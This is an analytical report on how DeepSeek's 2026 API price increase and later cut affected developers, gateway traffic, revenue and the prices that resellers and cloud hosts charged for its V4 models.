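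If DeepSeek knew in August that a cheaper model was weeks away, it may have raised prices to hold down demand until the model was ready. That would fit the shortage of computing power, but the company has not said this was the reason.

DeepSeek wrote that it had cut the price because the new architecture let it serve more users for less money. The pattern of the cuts supports this. Compared with V4-Flash's August prices, the price of cached input, where the smaller cache saves the most, fell by 60%. The price of uncached input, which the model now processes with half the parameters it uses to generate output, fell by a third, and the price of output fell by 11%.

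李 (2026), in *Deepseek官宣降价！缓存命中单价0.02元、未命中1元，价差50倍*, saw a commercial motive in the same pattern. Coding assistants, customer-service bots and other agents reuse a lot of text, and the more a company builds around one API, the harder it is to leave, so cheap cached input attracts the customers who are most likely to stay. This is plausible, but the fiftyfold gap between cached and uncached prices that 李 emphasised was not new. V4-Flash had the same gap before August, and the narrower thirtyfold gap that DeepSeek introduced lasted less than a month.

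Lower costs made the cut affordable, but DeepSeek could have kept the August prices and taken the savings as profit. It publishes no cost figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the savings it passed on. Its fundraising does not settle why it cut prices either, since it has both cut and raised them while seeking investors. In September, 刘 relayed market reports of a new funding round worth 50 billion yuan, on which DeepSeek had not commented.

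The evidence most strongly suggests that DeepSeek replaced V4-Pro with a model that it had planned before August and that was cheaper to run. Pressure from customers or competitors may have influenced how much of the saving DeepSeek passed on to customers, and perhaps how quickly it withdrew V4-Pro, but nothing the company has published shows this.

### Prices up to December 2026

DeepSeek's token prices appear to have stayed at their September level through late November. On 26 November, OpenRouter showed V4.1-Flash-1017 at $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output, the same as DeepSeek's off-peak rates, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026). This is only modest confirmation because the displayed price changes often; two days earlier it was $0.03 and $0.20.

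However, customers who use DeepSeek's extra services now pay fees on top of the usual token charges. With the October update, DeepSeek opened its web search and page-fetching services to all API customers at $0.75 per thousand calls each. At that rate, a thousand searches cost about as much as the whole example job off-peak. Searches through some coding tools remained free until the end of October. On 13 November, DeepSeek (2026) made more features of its consumer app available through the API for a fee, including file reading and speech.

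By 23 November, DeepSeek had not launched V4.1-Pro, the larger model that is supposed to succeed V4-Pro, or published a price for it. On 8 November, 快科技 reported that DeepSeek seemed to be testing it under the V4-Pro name. A developer had found that the model answering V4-Pro requests passed 32 of 50 tasks, up from 24 for the August version. 快科技 also reported hopes of a release within a week.

The test score does not prove that V4.1-Pro was running, because DeepSeek had been answering V4-Pro requests with V4.1-Flash since September. DeepSeek had said from the start that V4.1-Flash was the better model, so the developer should have seen an improvement over August's V4-Pro even without V4.1-Pro.

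The launch of V4.1-Pro could change bills again, because DeepSeek promised to charge V4-Pro requests at V4.1-Flash rates only until then. Customers whose software still requests V4-Pro do not know which model will handle those requests after the launch, or what it will cost. They can avoid the uncertainty by requesting V4.1-Flash by name.

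## Did customers complain, adapt or leave?

The August prices lasted about four weeks. Some developers complained, mainly about V4-Pro's price at peak hours, and customers could cut their bills considerably without leaving DeepSeek. DeepSeek's traffic on both Vercel AI Gateway and OpenRouter was higher in the autumn than before the increase. But the company released one popular model shortly before the increase and another shortly after it, so the effect of the price is hard to isolate.

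### What developers said

Criticism began before DeepSeek published any figures. TechCentral.ie's *DeepSeek announces steep price increase due to rising demand* (2026) cites an X post by the AI developer Michael Guo, who thought raising prices then could be risky because new models from Meta, OpenAI and others performed about as well at competitive prices. The timing was awkward because OpenAI had just cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna.

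On the evening of 13 August, 刘 gathered reactions to the actual price list. One developer said that V4-Pro now cost as much as comparable models and was not worth the money at peak times. Another user hoped that Huawei's new Ascend chips would soon be plentiful enough for DeepSeek to cut prices again. The increase did not affect people who used DeepSeek's free website and app, where they could already try the finished V4-Pro by selecting "expert mode".

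Whether V4-Pro had become poor value depends on which models it is compared with. At peak, its blended price was about a fifth below what Zhipu's GLM-5.1 had cost in June. But 刘 also cites an early ranking from Arena.ai, where users vote on models' answers. The ranking, based on few votes, placed V4-Pro second among open-weight models, behind Kimi K3, whose output price was nearly four times V4-Pro's peak price.

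American flagship models cost far more than DeepSeek's. Before the increase, an average task cost about 3 cents on the finished V4-Flash and $3.15 on Claude Fable 5, according to figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis reported by TechCentral.ie. At four times its earlier cost, V4-Flash would still cost about 12 cents per task, or about a twenty-sixth as much as Fable 5. This does not rebut Guo's argument, because he was comparing DeepSeek with competitively priced American models, and a customer with simple work was unlikely to consider Fable 5.

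Constantin (2026) concluded in *DeepSeek built a Claude Code rival, then quadrupled its prices* that DeepSeek had stopped competing on price and was building a product to charge for. DeepSeek cut its prices again within a month, so the first half of that conclusion was premature.

These reports quote very few people. Guo is the only developer they name, and he was reacting to the warning rather than the prices. The people 刘 quoted are anonymous, and none of them disclosed a bill or said they had switched providers.

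Slightly better evidence that some customers stayed comes from September. 财新网 reported that developers objected when DeepSeek announced it would redirect V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash. People who object to losing a model are usually still using it, and by then users had been paying the August prices for more than three weeks.

### How customers could lower the bill

The earlier example job, with 90% of its input cached, went from 9.2 yuan on V4-Pro to 38.7 yuan at peak. The table shows what a customer could save by changing one thing at a time, and in the last row two things at once:

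| Change | New bill | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the cached share of input from 90% to 95% | 34.4 yuan | 11% |
| Halve the output by choosing a lower reasoning effort | 25.2 yuan | 35% |
| Run the job off-peak | 19.4 yuan | 50% |
| Use V4-Flash instead of V4-Pro | 12.9 yuan | 67% |
| Use V4-Flash off-peak | 6.5 yuan | 83% |

Only the last of these brings the bill below its old level.

Making better use of the cache is the least disruptive change, because the model receives the same information and performs the same task. The discount applies only to text that matches from the first token, so developers benefit from putting fixed instructions and documents first and anything new at the end. A program that writes the current time at the top of every request loses the discount on everything below it. The saving in the table is small because 90% of the input was already cached. A customer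 who went from no cached input to 90% would cut the peak bill from 117 yuan to 38.7 yuan.

Reasoning effort affects the most expensive tokens. DeepSeek recommended the lowest of its three levels for simple tasks, the middle one for everyday agent work and the highest for very complex problems. The halving in the table is an illustration, since both the reduction and the loss of quality vary from task to task. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, asked the new V4-Pro to draw a pelican on a bicycle at each level and got three very different pictures. He had not noticed such a difference with any other model. The test is light-hearted, but it suggests that developers should check the results before lowering the setting to save money.

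A coding agent that rereads a long history may save more by shortening that history than by shortening its output. In the earlier example with 99 million cached tokens, output cost 27 of the 65.7 yuan, so halving it would save 21%. Halving the history, for instance by replacing old steps with a summary, would save up to 23%. The actual saving would be lower because the agent has to write the summary and DeepSeek has to process it as new text.

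Moving work off-peak suits jobs that nobody is waiting for, such as classifying a day's documents. Customers in the Americas got much of this saving without doing anything, because DeepSeek's peak hours fell in their evening and night:

| City, in August | First peak period | Second peak period |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 21:00 to midnight | 02:00 to 06:00 |
| San Francisco | 18:00 to 21:00 | 23:00 to 03:00 |
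| São Paulo | 22:00 to 01:00 | 03:00 to 07:00 |

Companies often run large batch jobs overnight. An American company that did this would have paid DeepSeek's highest prices, and could have halved the cost by running the jobs during its working day.

Customers could also keep using DeepSeek's models through another host. They could do this immediately with V4-Flash, because DeepSeek had published the weights of the version released on 31 July. On 12 August, Willison found the finished V4-Pro available only through DeepSeek's API and could not confirm that the company would publish the weights, though he thought it likely. Until it did, V4-Pro customers who wanted another host had to go back to the April preview.

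Replacing the model altogether was not much harder. On 13 August, DeepSeek released an early version of DeepSeek Harness, an agent program that lets a model read files, edit code and browse the web until it finishes a task. According to Constantin, even this program lets users plug in models from other companies.

### Small bills, spread over several models

Many customers were already using competing models. Vercel publishes a monthly index of the traffic through its gateway, which amounts to tens of trillions of tokens. The edition covering May, *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026), reports that most applications with more than a million requests used at least 11 different models. Relying on a single model was common only among the smallest applications. Large customers can therefore usually send DeepSeek somewhat less work rather than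 leave it.

DeepSeek also accounted for only about 1% of these customers' spending in May, although it processed 17% of the gateway's tokens. If its prices had quadrupled that month and usage had stayed the same, the gateway's customers would have paid about 3% more in total, but a small company that ran everything on DeepSeek would have paid four times as much.

Ruben Garcia Jr., a developer in Dallas, divided his work this way, according to *DeepSeek涨价背后* (林见, 2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu that draws on his interview with the magazine Rest of World. He spent about $700 a month on AI. Of that, $500 went to Claude and ChatGPT for planning and checking, and $200 went to MiniMax, Kimi and Xiaomi's MiMo, which did about 90% of the tasks.

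DeepSeek was not on Garcia's list, but a DeepSeek customer with a similar budget would see its total bill rise by 29% if the price of the work it gives to cheap models doubled. Moving that work to Claude would cost far more, so it would be more sensible to compare the cheap models with one another.

In July, the average V4-Flash token cost a sixteenth of the gateway's overall average and the average token of OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano cost a sixth, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The increase would have raised V4-Flash's off-peak price to about an eighth of July's overall average and its peak price to about a quarter. V4-Flash had been well under half the price of GPT-5-Nano. After the increase, it would still have been cheaper off-peak but about one and a half times the price at peak.

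This calculation is rough because customers use the two models with different mixes of input and output, but it supports Guo's point that DeepSeek had cheap American competition. DeepSeek had more room to raise its prices before matching those of the newer Chinese models. Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models in July, so even if DeepSeek had quadrupled its prices, they would still have cost nearly three times as much.

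### Traffic on Vercel's gateway

DeepSeek had less than 1% of the gateway's tokens in April and about a quarter in July, when it overtook Google to become the second-largest developer by volume after Anthropic. The June figure comes from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). For August and September, the available figures mostly cover open-weight models as a group:

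| 2026 | DeepSeek, share of tokens | Open-weight models, share of tokens | Open-weight models, share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | under 1% | 11% | under 4% |
| May | 17% | – | under 4% |
| June | 22.6% | 29% | under 4% |
| July | about 25% | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | – | 56% | 14% |
| September | 58% (reported) | over 70% | – |

*Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) gives figures for August, when DeepSeek's new prices applied for 15 of the 31 days. Open-weight models still gained 20 percentage points that month, their largest monthly gain in the table, and the average price per token on the gateway fell by 23.2%. For larger teams, meaning those that used more than 10 million tokens in each of the two months, the median cost of a token was 7.6% lower in August than in July.

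Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, announced that open-weight models had reached a record 62% of tokens on 22 August, five days after the new prices took effect (quoted in Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*). That was a Saturday, which may have raised the share, because office work relies more on expensive closed models and probably falls off at weekends. Neither the daily nor the monthly figure separates DeepSeek from its Chinese competitors, so a customer who moved from V4-Pro to Kimi K3 would have left the open-weight share unchanged.

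According to the spending figures, open-weight tokens cost about a quarter of the gateway's average price in both July and August, while that average fell by nearly a quarter. The average open-weight token therefore became about 20% cheaper, even though DeepSeek raised its prices halfway through August. Most of the added traffic must have gone to very cheap models. The most likely candidate is the finished V4-Flash, especially in the first half of August, when it still sold at the old price.

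Open-weight models processed more than 70% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in September, according to a report on Vercel's October index by the German technology site heise online (2026). The report also noted a growing willingness to switch. DeepSeek alone reportedly had 58% of tokens and 6.6% of spending. If so, its share of tokens had more than doubled since July.

Part of DeepSeek's larger share of spending comes from the price increase itself. Vercel calculates spending by multiplying each developer's tokens by the published list price, so a higher list price raises DeepSeek's share even if customers don't use it more. In May, DeepSeek's tokens cost about 6% of the gateway's average price. The September figures imply about 11%.

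DeepSeek's traffic was already growing very fast before the price increase, so it is more useful to compare its later growth with that earlier pace. Total traffic on the gateway rose 29% in June and 59% in July. DeepSeek's share was also growing, so its own volume rose by about 70% in June and 75% in July, at unchanged prices. To keep up that pace, its volume had to triple between July and September. If its reported 58% share is right, it did so as long as the gateway's total traffic grew by at least 30% over those two months, which is likely given the growth in July alone. DeepSeek's growth therefore shows no visible slowdown after the price increase, though it might have grown faster still at the old prices.

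The developers' complaints were about V4-Pro, whose customers may have behaved differently without affecting these totals much. In July, V4-Flash alone processed nearly a fifth of all tokens on the gateway, while V4-Pro and DeepSeek's older models together processed only about 5%. Even if every V4-Pro customer had left in August, the growth of V4-Flash would have hidden the loss.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

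OpenRouter's figures also show growth, and they identify individual models:

| Period, 2026 | Models counted | Tokens | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–7 August | V4-Flash, old and new versions | 11.3 trillion | 2.3 trillion |
| 28 September–4 October | V4.1-Flash | about 26 trillion | 3.7 trillion |
| 5–11 October | V4.1-Flash | 41 trillion | 5.9 trillion |

Lv reported the August figure. The last row comes from a Global Times report, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026). The middle row is calculated from the 60% increase over the previous week given in the same report. In October, V4.1-Flash processed more than three times as many tokens as the next model on the list, Zhipu's GLM 5.3 Flash. Customers could choose from several cheap Chinese models from other companies, and use of those models was also growing, but more slowly that week.

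V4.1-Flash's daily traffic in the second week of October was 2.6 times V4-Flash's in early August, up from 1.6 times a week earlier. The end of China's National Day holiday on 7 October may account for some of the jump. Both weeks came after the September price cut.

The October figures also include former V4-Pro customers, so some of V4.1-Flash's growth is probably existing DeepSeek traffic. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimated DeepSeek's total at 3 trillion tokens a day over the summer, with V4-Flash in the lead. The October figure of 5.9 trillion is about twice that.

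OpenRouter's total traffic was growing too. Asplund put it at about 250 trillion tokens a month, while in October OpenRouter processed 172 trillion in one week. Asplund's figures are too inconsistent to compare DeepSeek's share in the two periods. The four Chinese developers listed would account for nearly three quarters of the 250 trillion, but Asplund's estimate for all Chinese open-source developers is just over half. The daily and monthly figures may come from different dates.

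Chu's national totals also need caution, because they probably cover only the models near the top of the ranking. Chu reports that Chinese models processed 86.7 trillion tokens that week and American models 19 trillion, which leaves 66 trillion of the week's 172 trillion unaccounted for. The top five models, all Chinese, make up 82 trillion of the Chinese total. The missing tokens do not affect the figure for V4.1-Flash, which had 24% of OpenRouter's traffic.

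### Revenue

DeepSeek's revenue has reportedly reached an annual rate of more than $1 billion, up from less than $500 million some months earlier, so the higher prices clearly brought in more than any lost customers took away. Many customers may still have left, because a company that doubles its prices can lose up to half its traffic before its revenue falls.

For a customer with a steady load day and night, V4-Pro cost 2.7 times as much from 17 August. DeepSeek could have lost 63% of this traffic and still earned the same revenue from it, or lost a quarter and doubled that revenue. At September prices, a former V4-Flash customer with a steady load pays about 2.1 times as much as in July for the example job.

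In an essay, 林见 described the August increase as an experiment in pricing power, meaning DeepSeek's ability to charge more and keep its customers, but noted that open weights complicate the experiment. Much of the use of Chinese open-weight models goes through cloud companies and other hosts, so the model's developer gets neither the customer nor the revenue. DeepSeek's revenue could therefore stagnate while its models became more popular, or grow while some of its customers moved to other hosts.

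### Separating the price from the new models

Customers often changed models even when prices didn't change. In July, three in four of the larger teams on Vercel's gateway moved at least a tenth of their traffic between models, and three in five moved at least a quarter. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reported in November that models on the gateway had a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic ran on models less than two months old. So some customers would have left V4-Pro between mid-August and the end of September regardless of its price.

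DeepSeek's share of particular kinds of work also changed a lot before the increase. Its share of the tokens that coding agents used on the gateway fell from 49% in May to nearly a third in July, although its prices had not gone up. Its share of personal-assistant traffic more than tripled in July. If the fall in coding had come two months later, it would have looked like a reaction to the August prices.

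A popular new model can increase traffic by more than any plausible price effect would reduce it. Daily volume for GLM 5.2 on the gateway grew about fiftyfold in the two weeks after Zhipu released it on 16 June. The finished V4-Flash came out 17 days before DeepSeek's increase, and V4.1-Flash came out 24 days after it. August's total therefore combines the adoption of V4-Flash with customers' response to its price, and September's does the same for V4.1-Flash.

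Customers on the same gateway have responded to price in other cases. Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash in May at a higher price than its predecessor. By the end of the month, the new model had 7% of the Flash family's tokens, while the old one still had 90%. Vercel took this as a sign that teams satisfied with the old model would not yet pay more.

In August, nine in ten teams that had been using Claude Fable 5 reduced their use of it, and more of them moved to Opus 5 than to any other model. Opus 5 cost about half as much per token, but it was also newer. Kitson still reasonably concluded that a developer can keep customers by offering them a cheaper model of its own. DeepSeek already had a smaller, cheaper model, V4-Flash, but it had raised the prices of V4-Flash and V4-Pro by nearly the same proportion. The increase therefore gave V4-Pro customers little new reason to switch to V4-Flash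 unless they relied heavily on cached input.

Unlike Google's customers, DeepSeek's could not keep the old model at the old price from DeepSeek itself, because the increase applied to everything it sold through the API. Customers who kept using V4-Flash may therefore still have objected strongly to the price, if the alternatives were worse or even more expensive.

DeepSeek's price schedule allows a cleaner test of price sensitivity than monthly totals do, because the price changes within the day while the model stays the same. The price halves at noon Beijing time and doubles again at 14:00. If customers are sensitive to price, some traffic should have moved from late morning into the lunch break after 17 August. The weekend discount that began on 23 August allows a second comparison. DeepSeek could run both tests on its own hourly records, but the results would mostly reflect rescheduling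 and would miss customers who had left.

The customers whose prices rose most are probably the ones the gateways cover least. Vercel and OpenRouter are American companies, and an American customer working office hours paid only the off-peak price. A Chinese company that buys directly from DeepSeek and serves its users during the Beijing working day paid mostly peak prices. It would also have had to rewrite or reconfigure its software to leave, whereas gateways make switching easy for their customers. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* warns more generally that Vercel is one gateway and that its figures should not be treated as market share. Spending records, such as those the expense-management company Ramp has on US businesses, cover some customers who do not use gateways, but not those in China.

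The two gateways also count a change of host differently. OpenRouter ranks tokens by model, so a customer who kept using V4-Flash but bought it from a cheaper host would still appear as DeepSeek traffic. Vercel writes in its notes to the June figures that it classifies volume by provider and counts the developers that serve their own models. Read literally, this means a request answered by another host does not count towards DeepSeek's share.

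If Vercel used the same method in September, DeepSeek's own traffic grew despite any departures to other hosts. But the method may have changed, because Vercel gave the open-weight share for April as 11% in its summer reports and 13% in the September one. Some hosts were preparing for more business. Ollama, which lets people run open-weight models on their own machines and also serves them from its own, was already adding capacity in the United States and Europe a week before DeepSeek's increase, because its customers were adopting the new V4-Flash faster than any earlier model.

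## What did resellers and independent hosts charge?

After DeepSeek's increase, customers could still buy V4-Flash at its old price or less, because other companies ran the model and set their own prices. But no other host had matched DeepSeek's old V4-Pro price before August, and later offers below it were brief. Among the big Chinese cloud companies, Tencent began charging the new prices the day they took effect, and Alibaba raised its V4-Flash price two months later.

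### Who can sell a DeepSeek model

DeepSeek published the weights of the finished V4-Flash on 31 July, when those of April's V4-Pro were already available. Willison (2026) gives the size of the V4-Flash download as 167 gigabytes in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*. Willison later added to his August post on the finished V4-Pro that its weights, 893 gigabytes, had appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They carry the MIT licence, which lets a company sell access to the model without paying DeepSeek or asking its permission, and by early September independent hosts were doing so.

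Few customers would save money by running the model themselves. The cheapest cloud server that can hold V4-Flash at full precision costs about $33 an hour, according to CloudPrice's price-comparison page, *DeepSeek V4 731 Flash*. At DeepSeek's August off-peak price, a customer would have to run 35 of the earlier example jobs, of 11 million tokens each, every hour to break even. The published file would fit on a smaller machine, but a single customer usually couldn't keep even that machine as busy as a host serving many customers could.

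Gateways add to the pressure on prices because an expensive host can lose traffic without any customer deciding to leave it. According to OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, the gateway normally weighs price against speed when it picks a host for each request, and customers can ask for the cheapest or fastest host instead.

### DeepSeek had been the cheapest seller

Before August, other hosts did little to hold down DeepSeek's prices because they charged more. In June, TokenMonopoly's *Best value DeepSeek V4 Pro API providers* compared what 15 sellers of V4-Pro charged for a monthly load of 150 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens, without any cache discount. DeepSeek charged $91, Baidu was next at $160, and the American host DeepInfra charged $273. Fireworks AI and Parasail each charged $365, the same as at DeepSeek's April launch prices, so they had apparently never followed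 its 75% cut.

At DeepSeek's August prices, the same work cost $158 off-peak and $317 at peak. If the others kept their June prices, DeepSeek fell from first place to sixth during peak hours. DeepInfra did keep its price. In early September, its *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* listed the finished model at $1.30 for input and $2.60 for output, which again comes to $273.

### V4-Flash at the old price

The first cheaper alternatives to DeepSeek's new V4-Flash price were available within two weeks. In late August, Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* listed the model at $0.09 for input and $0.18 for output, or about half that for customers willing to wait up to 24 hours. Without the wait, the example job cost 45 cents, the same as DeepSeek charged before the increase.

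By late November, CloudPrice was tracking 21 sellers. The table sets some of them beside DeepSeek's own prices, in dollars per million tokens:

| V4-Flash-0731 | Cached input | Uncached input | Output | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, before 17 August | 0.0028 | 0.14 | 0.28 | $0.45 |
| DeepSeek, from 17 August, off-peak | 0.007 | 0.22 | 0.66 | $0.94 |
| DeepSeek, from 17 August, peak | 0.014 | 0.44 | 1.32 | $1.89 |
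| DeepInfra | 0.015 | 0.06 | 0.18 | $0.38 |
| Baseten | 0.028 | 0.13 | 0.26 | $0.64 |
| Together AI | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.28 | $0.69 |
| Weights & Biases | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.27 | $0.85 |
| Fireworks AI | 0.007 | 0.22 | 0.66 | $0.94 |
| Microsoft Azure, Cloudflare | 0.014 | 0.44 | 1.32 | $1.89 |
| Scaleway | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.80 | $1.92 |
| Novita | 0.028 | 0.44 | 1.32 | $2.01 |
| Alibaba | 0.04 | 0.44 | 1.32 | $2.12 |

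Seven of the 21 sellers charged no more than DeepSeek's old price for uncached input and output. Another seven charged exactly its August peak price for both, at all hours. Azure and Cloudflare also matched the cached price, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. DeepSeek had withdrawn V4-Flash by then, so these sellers were charging a price that DeepSeek no longer charged for anything.

Azure could charge five times as much as DeepInfra for the example job because it sells more than tokens. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, Microsoft promises a single bill, its own security and support, and no dependence on a third party. A company that already buys computing from Microsoft may well pay extra for that.

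OpenRouter customers mostly paid the low prices. In early December, about 95% of the tokens it sent to V4-Flash went to offers priced at 28 cents or less for output, and less than 1% went to offers above a dollar. This is partly because OpenRouter itself favors cheap hosts.

OpenRouter's displayed price is a poor guide to any one host's pricing. On 26 November it was $0.06 for input and $0.18 for output, according to overfeed.news. The site's headline attributed the change to DeepSeek, but the prices were DeepInfra's. The site recorded 42 price changes in 91 days, with input prices ranging from $0.005 to $0.44. Many of these changes probably occurred only because a different host had moved to the top of the list.

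The low prices at other hosts are some evidence against the view that DeepSeek raised its prices because it was losing money on every token. If several companies could sell V4-Flash at or below the old price for months, that price may have covered the cost of running the model, at least on their hardware. The evidence isn't conclusive, since hosts don't have to pay for training and some may accept losses to win customers.

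### V4-Pro cost more almost everywhere

We need to correct DeepSeek's own V4-Pro price before comparing other hosts' prices with it. According to Yotta Labs (2026), DeepSeek planned to redirect V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash from 14 September but dropped the plan before that date. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* supports this account. In late November it still listed DeepSeek among 17 hosts of the model, and two of the offers exactly matched DeepSeek's August off-peak prices. The August prices for V4-Pro therefore seem to have lasted well beyond four weeks, and customers who stayed with the model did not automatically get the September reduction.

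| V4-Pro-0813, dollars per million tokens | Cached input | Uncached input | Output | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, before 17 August | 0.003625 | 0.435 | 0.87 | $1.34 |
| DeepSeek, from 17 August, off-peak | 0.022 | 0.66 | 1.98 | $2.84 |
| DeepSeek, from 17 August, peak | 0.044 | 1.32 | 3.96 | $5.68 |
| DeepInfra, early September | 0.10 | 1.30 | 2.60 | $4.80 |
| SiliconFlow, early September | 0.044 | 1.32 | 3.96 | $5.68 |
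| Doubleword, immediate | 0.13 | 1.32 | 3.96 | $6.45 |
| Doubleword, within 24 hours | 0.07 | 0.66 | 1.98 | $3.27 |
| Lowest regular output price on OpenRouter, late November | 0.058 | 0.58 | 1.74 | $2.85 |

SiliconFlow's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* lists the same prices as DeepSeek's peak rates. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* matches those rates for uncached input and output, although Doubleword charged much less than DeepSeek for the smaller V4-Flash. SiliconFlow's *关于DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* also undercuts DeepSeek's peak price for that model, listing DeepSeek's off-peak rates of $0.22 and $0.66.

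In late November, no offer on OpenRouter beat DeepSeek's off-peak price for the example job by more than two cents. Hosts could therefore save V4-Pro customers money during DeepSeek's peak hours, but they could not match the old price. V4-Pro is harder to supply than V4-Flash because it uses 49 billion parameters for each token, compared with 13 billion.

Temporary discounts were an exception. About two days earlier, OpenRouter had listed one V4-Pro offer at 81% off, which cut the cost of the example job to $1.07, less than DeepSeek charged before August. Apparently the same offer was later listed at 50% off, and the job cost $2.82. A company could use such a discount for a batch of work but could hardly plan a product around it.

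### Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu

In early August, Alibaba Cloud's *deepseek-v4-flash* listed the finished V4-Flash in Beijing at 1 yuan for input and 2 yuan for output, the same as DeepSeek. The Singapore prices were 1.5 and 3 yuan. Cached input cost 0.2 yuan in Beijing, ten times DeepSeek's price. Alibaba did not change its prices when DeepSeek did, and Maxim AI's *deepseek-v4-flash-0731 Cost Calculator* still listed the model at $0.20 for input and $0.40 for output in late August. The example job cost 4.8 yuan at Alibaba's early August prices in Beijing, compared with 6.5 yuan at DeepSeek's off-peak prices after the increase.

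In October, Alibaba raised its input price for DeepSeek overnight from $0.20 to $0.44 and its output price from $0.40 to $1.32, without an announcement, according to *Alibaba quietly tripled DeepSeek prices* (Calloway, 20 October 2026). The figures come from a price tracker run by the newsletter's publisher, Stork.AI. In late November, CloudPrice listed the same new prices, but it also listed two other Alibaba storefronts at the old prices. Either the increase did not apply to all of Alibaba's customers or some of those entries were out of date.

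Alibaba almost certainly copied DeepSeek's August peak price, which it matched to the cent, though DeepSeek had stopped charging that price for V4-Flash nearly six weeks earlier. Alibaba was already selling the newer V4.1-Flash at $0.30 and $1.20, according to ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026), so its customers now paid more for the old model than for its successor. Alibaba may have wanted to move them to the new model.

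DeepInfra and others kept selling V4-Flash for a fraction of Alibaba's new price, which doesn't support Calloway's view that the increase was a sign subsidised AI was ending. The same tracker also recorded a 52% increase in the output price of one of Alibaba's own Qwen models that night, so Alibaba may have been revising its prices more widely.

Tencent sells DeepSeek's models in two ways. According to a notice of 8 August (Tencent Cloud, 2026), it released a "Vendor Direct" V4-Flash at the same time as DeepSeek, and separately offered a version still based on the April preview. The notice said billing for the preview-based version would not change. DeepSeek had not yet published its new prices, so the notice does not show what Tencent later charged for that version.

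Tencent passed on the whole increase for its vendor-direct models. The *Notice on DeepSeek-V4 Series Model Price Adjustment* (2026) from CloudBase, Tencent's platform for app developers, lists the same yuan prices, peak hours and starting time (midnight on 17 August) as DeepSeek. CloudBase also recalculated what was left of prepaid orders at the new rates, though customers could apply for a refund before the change. If Tencent pays DeepSeek for each of these requests, as the name "vendor-direct" suggests, it could hardly have kept the old price without taking a loss.

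Baidu had been the second-cheapest seller of V4-Pro in June. On 8 October it charged $0.30 and $1.20 for V4.1-Flash, the same as DeepSeek's peak prices, and its cached price matched too. A customer running work at night, China time, would therefore have paid Baidu twice what DeepSeek charged.

### When a low price gives a high bill

Cached-input prices explain most of the surprises. In November, Scaleway, a French cloud company, charged 39% less than Azure for V4-Flash output but nearly six times as much for cached input, so the example job cost slightly more on Scaleway.

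One V4-Pro host on OpenRouter charged 10 cents per million input tokens, cached or not, and $5 for output. Whether that was a bargain depended entirely on the job. Each of these produces 1 million output tokens:

| Input | DeepSeek, peak | This host |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million uncached | $17.16 | $6.00 |
| 1 million uncached, 9 million cached | $5.68 | $6.00 |
| 1 million uncached, 99 million cached | $9.64 | $14.99 |

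A coding agent that rereads a long history would have done better to stay with DeepSeek, even at peak.

Customers also get the discount only on input that the host recognises as cached. In early December, two V4-Flash offers on OpenRouter had the same list prices, $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. One charged 1 cent for cached input and recognised 82% of the input as cached, so its customers paid an average of 3.3 cents per million input tokens. The other charged 5 cents and recognised 34%, so its customers paid an average of 10.9 cents. Some of that gap may come from different kinds of work. But hosts generally keep separate caches, so a customer whose requests move between hosts can lose the discount.

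Comparison sites can also attribute a price to the wrong host. ModelIndex.ai advertised V4.1-Flash as available from Relace at 1.8 cents for input and 18 cents for output, but its own table lists Relace's output price as $1. The 18-cent price was from another host, Decart.

Hosts that charged more did not reliably provide better service. In early December, the V4-Flash offers on OpenRouter ran at between 23 and 173 tokens per second, and the two priced at the full $1.32 for output ran at fewer than 50. One host sold a priority service for V4-Pro at one and a half times its normal price, but in late November that service was available only about 80% of the time. When a host fails, OpenRouter passes the request to another, so the customer's software keeps running, though possibly at a higher price.

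Hosts can also save money by storing a model's parameters in fewer bits, which takes less memory but may make the answers worse. In October, Decart and Sail Research ran V4.1-Flash at 4 bits per parameter and DeepInfra ran it at 8. Decart was the cheapest of the three for the example job. A 4-bit label alone is weak evidence of lower quality. DeepSeek's own file for the finished V4-Flash averages about 4.4 bits per parameter, so a host running that model at 4 bits may have lost very little precision. Customers can compare quality by giving different hosts the same tasks.

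### Moonshot kept control of resale

Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July under stricter terms. The licence, quoted by Willison (2026), requires companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if their revenue, including affiliates', exceeds $20 million over any twelve months. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it.

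Smaller companies are exempt but would struggle to use the exemption, because K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs hardware that a user in a Hugging Face discussion estimated would cost around $1 million. The same user argued that hosts all charged about the same because each needed Moonshot's permission, which limited price competition. Willison's figures fit that argument. On the day of release, OpenRouter offered K3 from seven hosts, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

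One day's prices can't prove that the licence was the cause. Many V4-Pro hosts also matched DeepSeek's price, though no licence required them to. But any V4-Pro host is free to undercut DeepSeek when it has spare capacity, and by November several did so at peak hours. A large K3 host would first have to reach terms with K3's developer before undercutting it.

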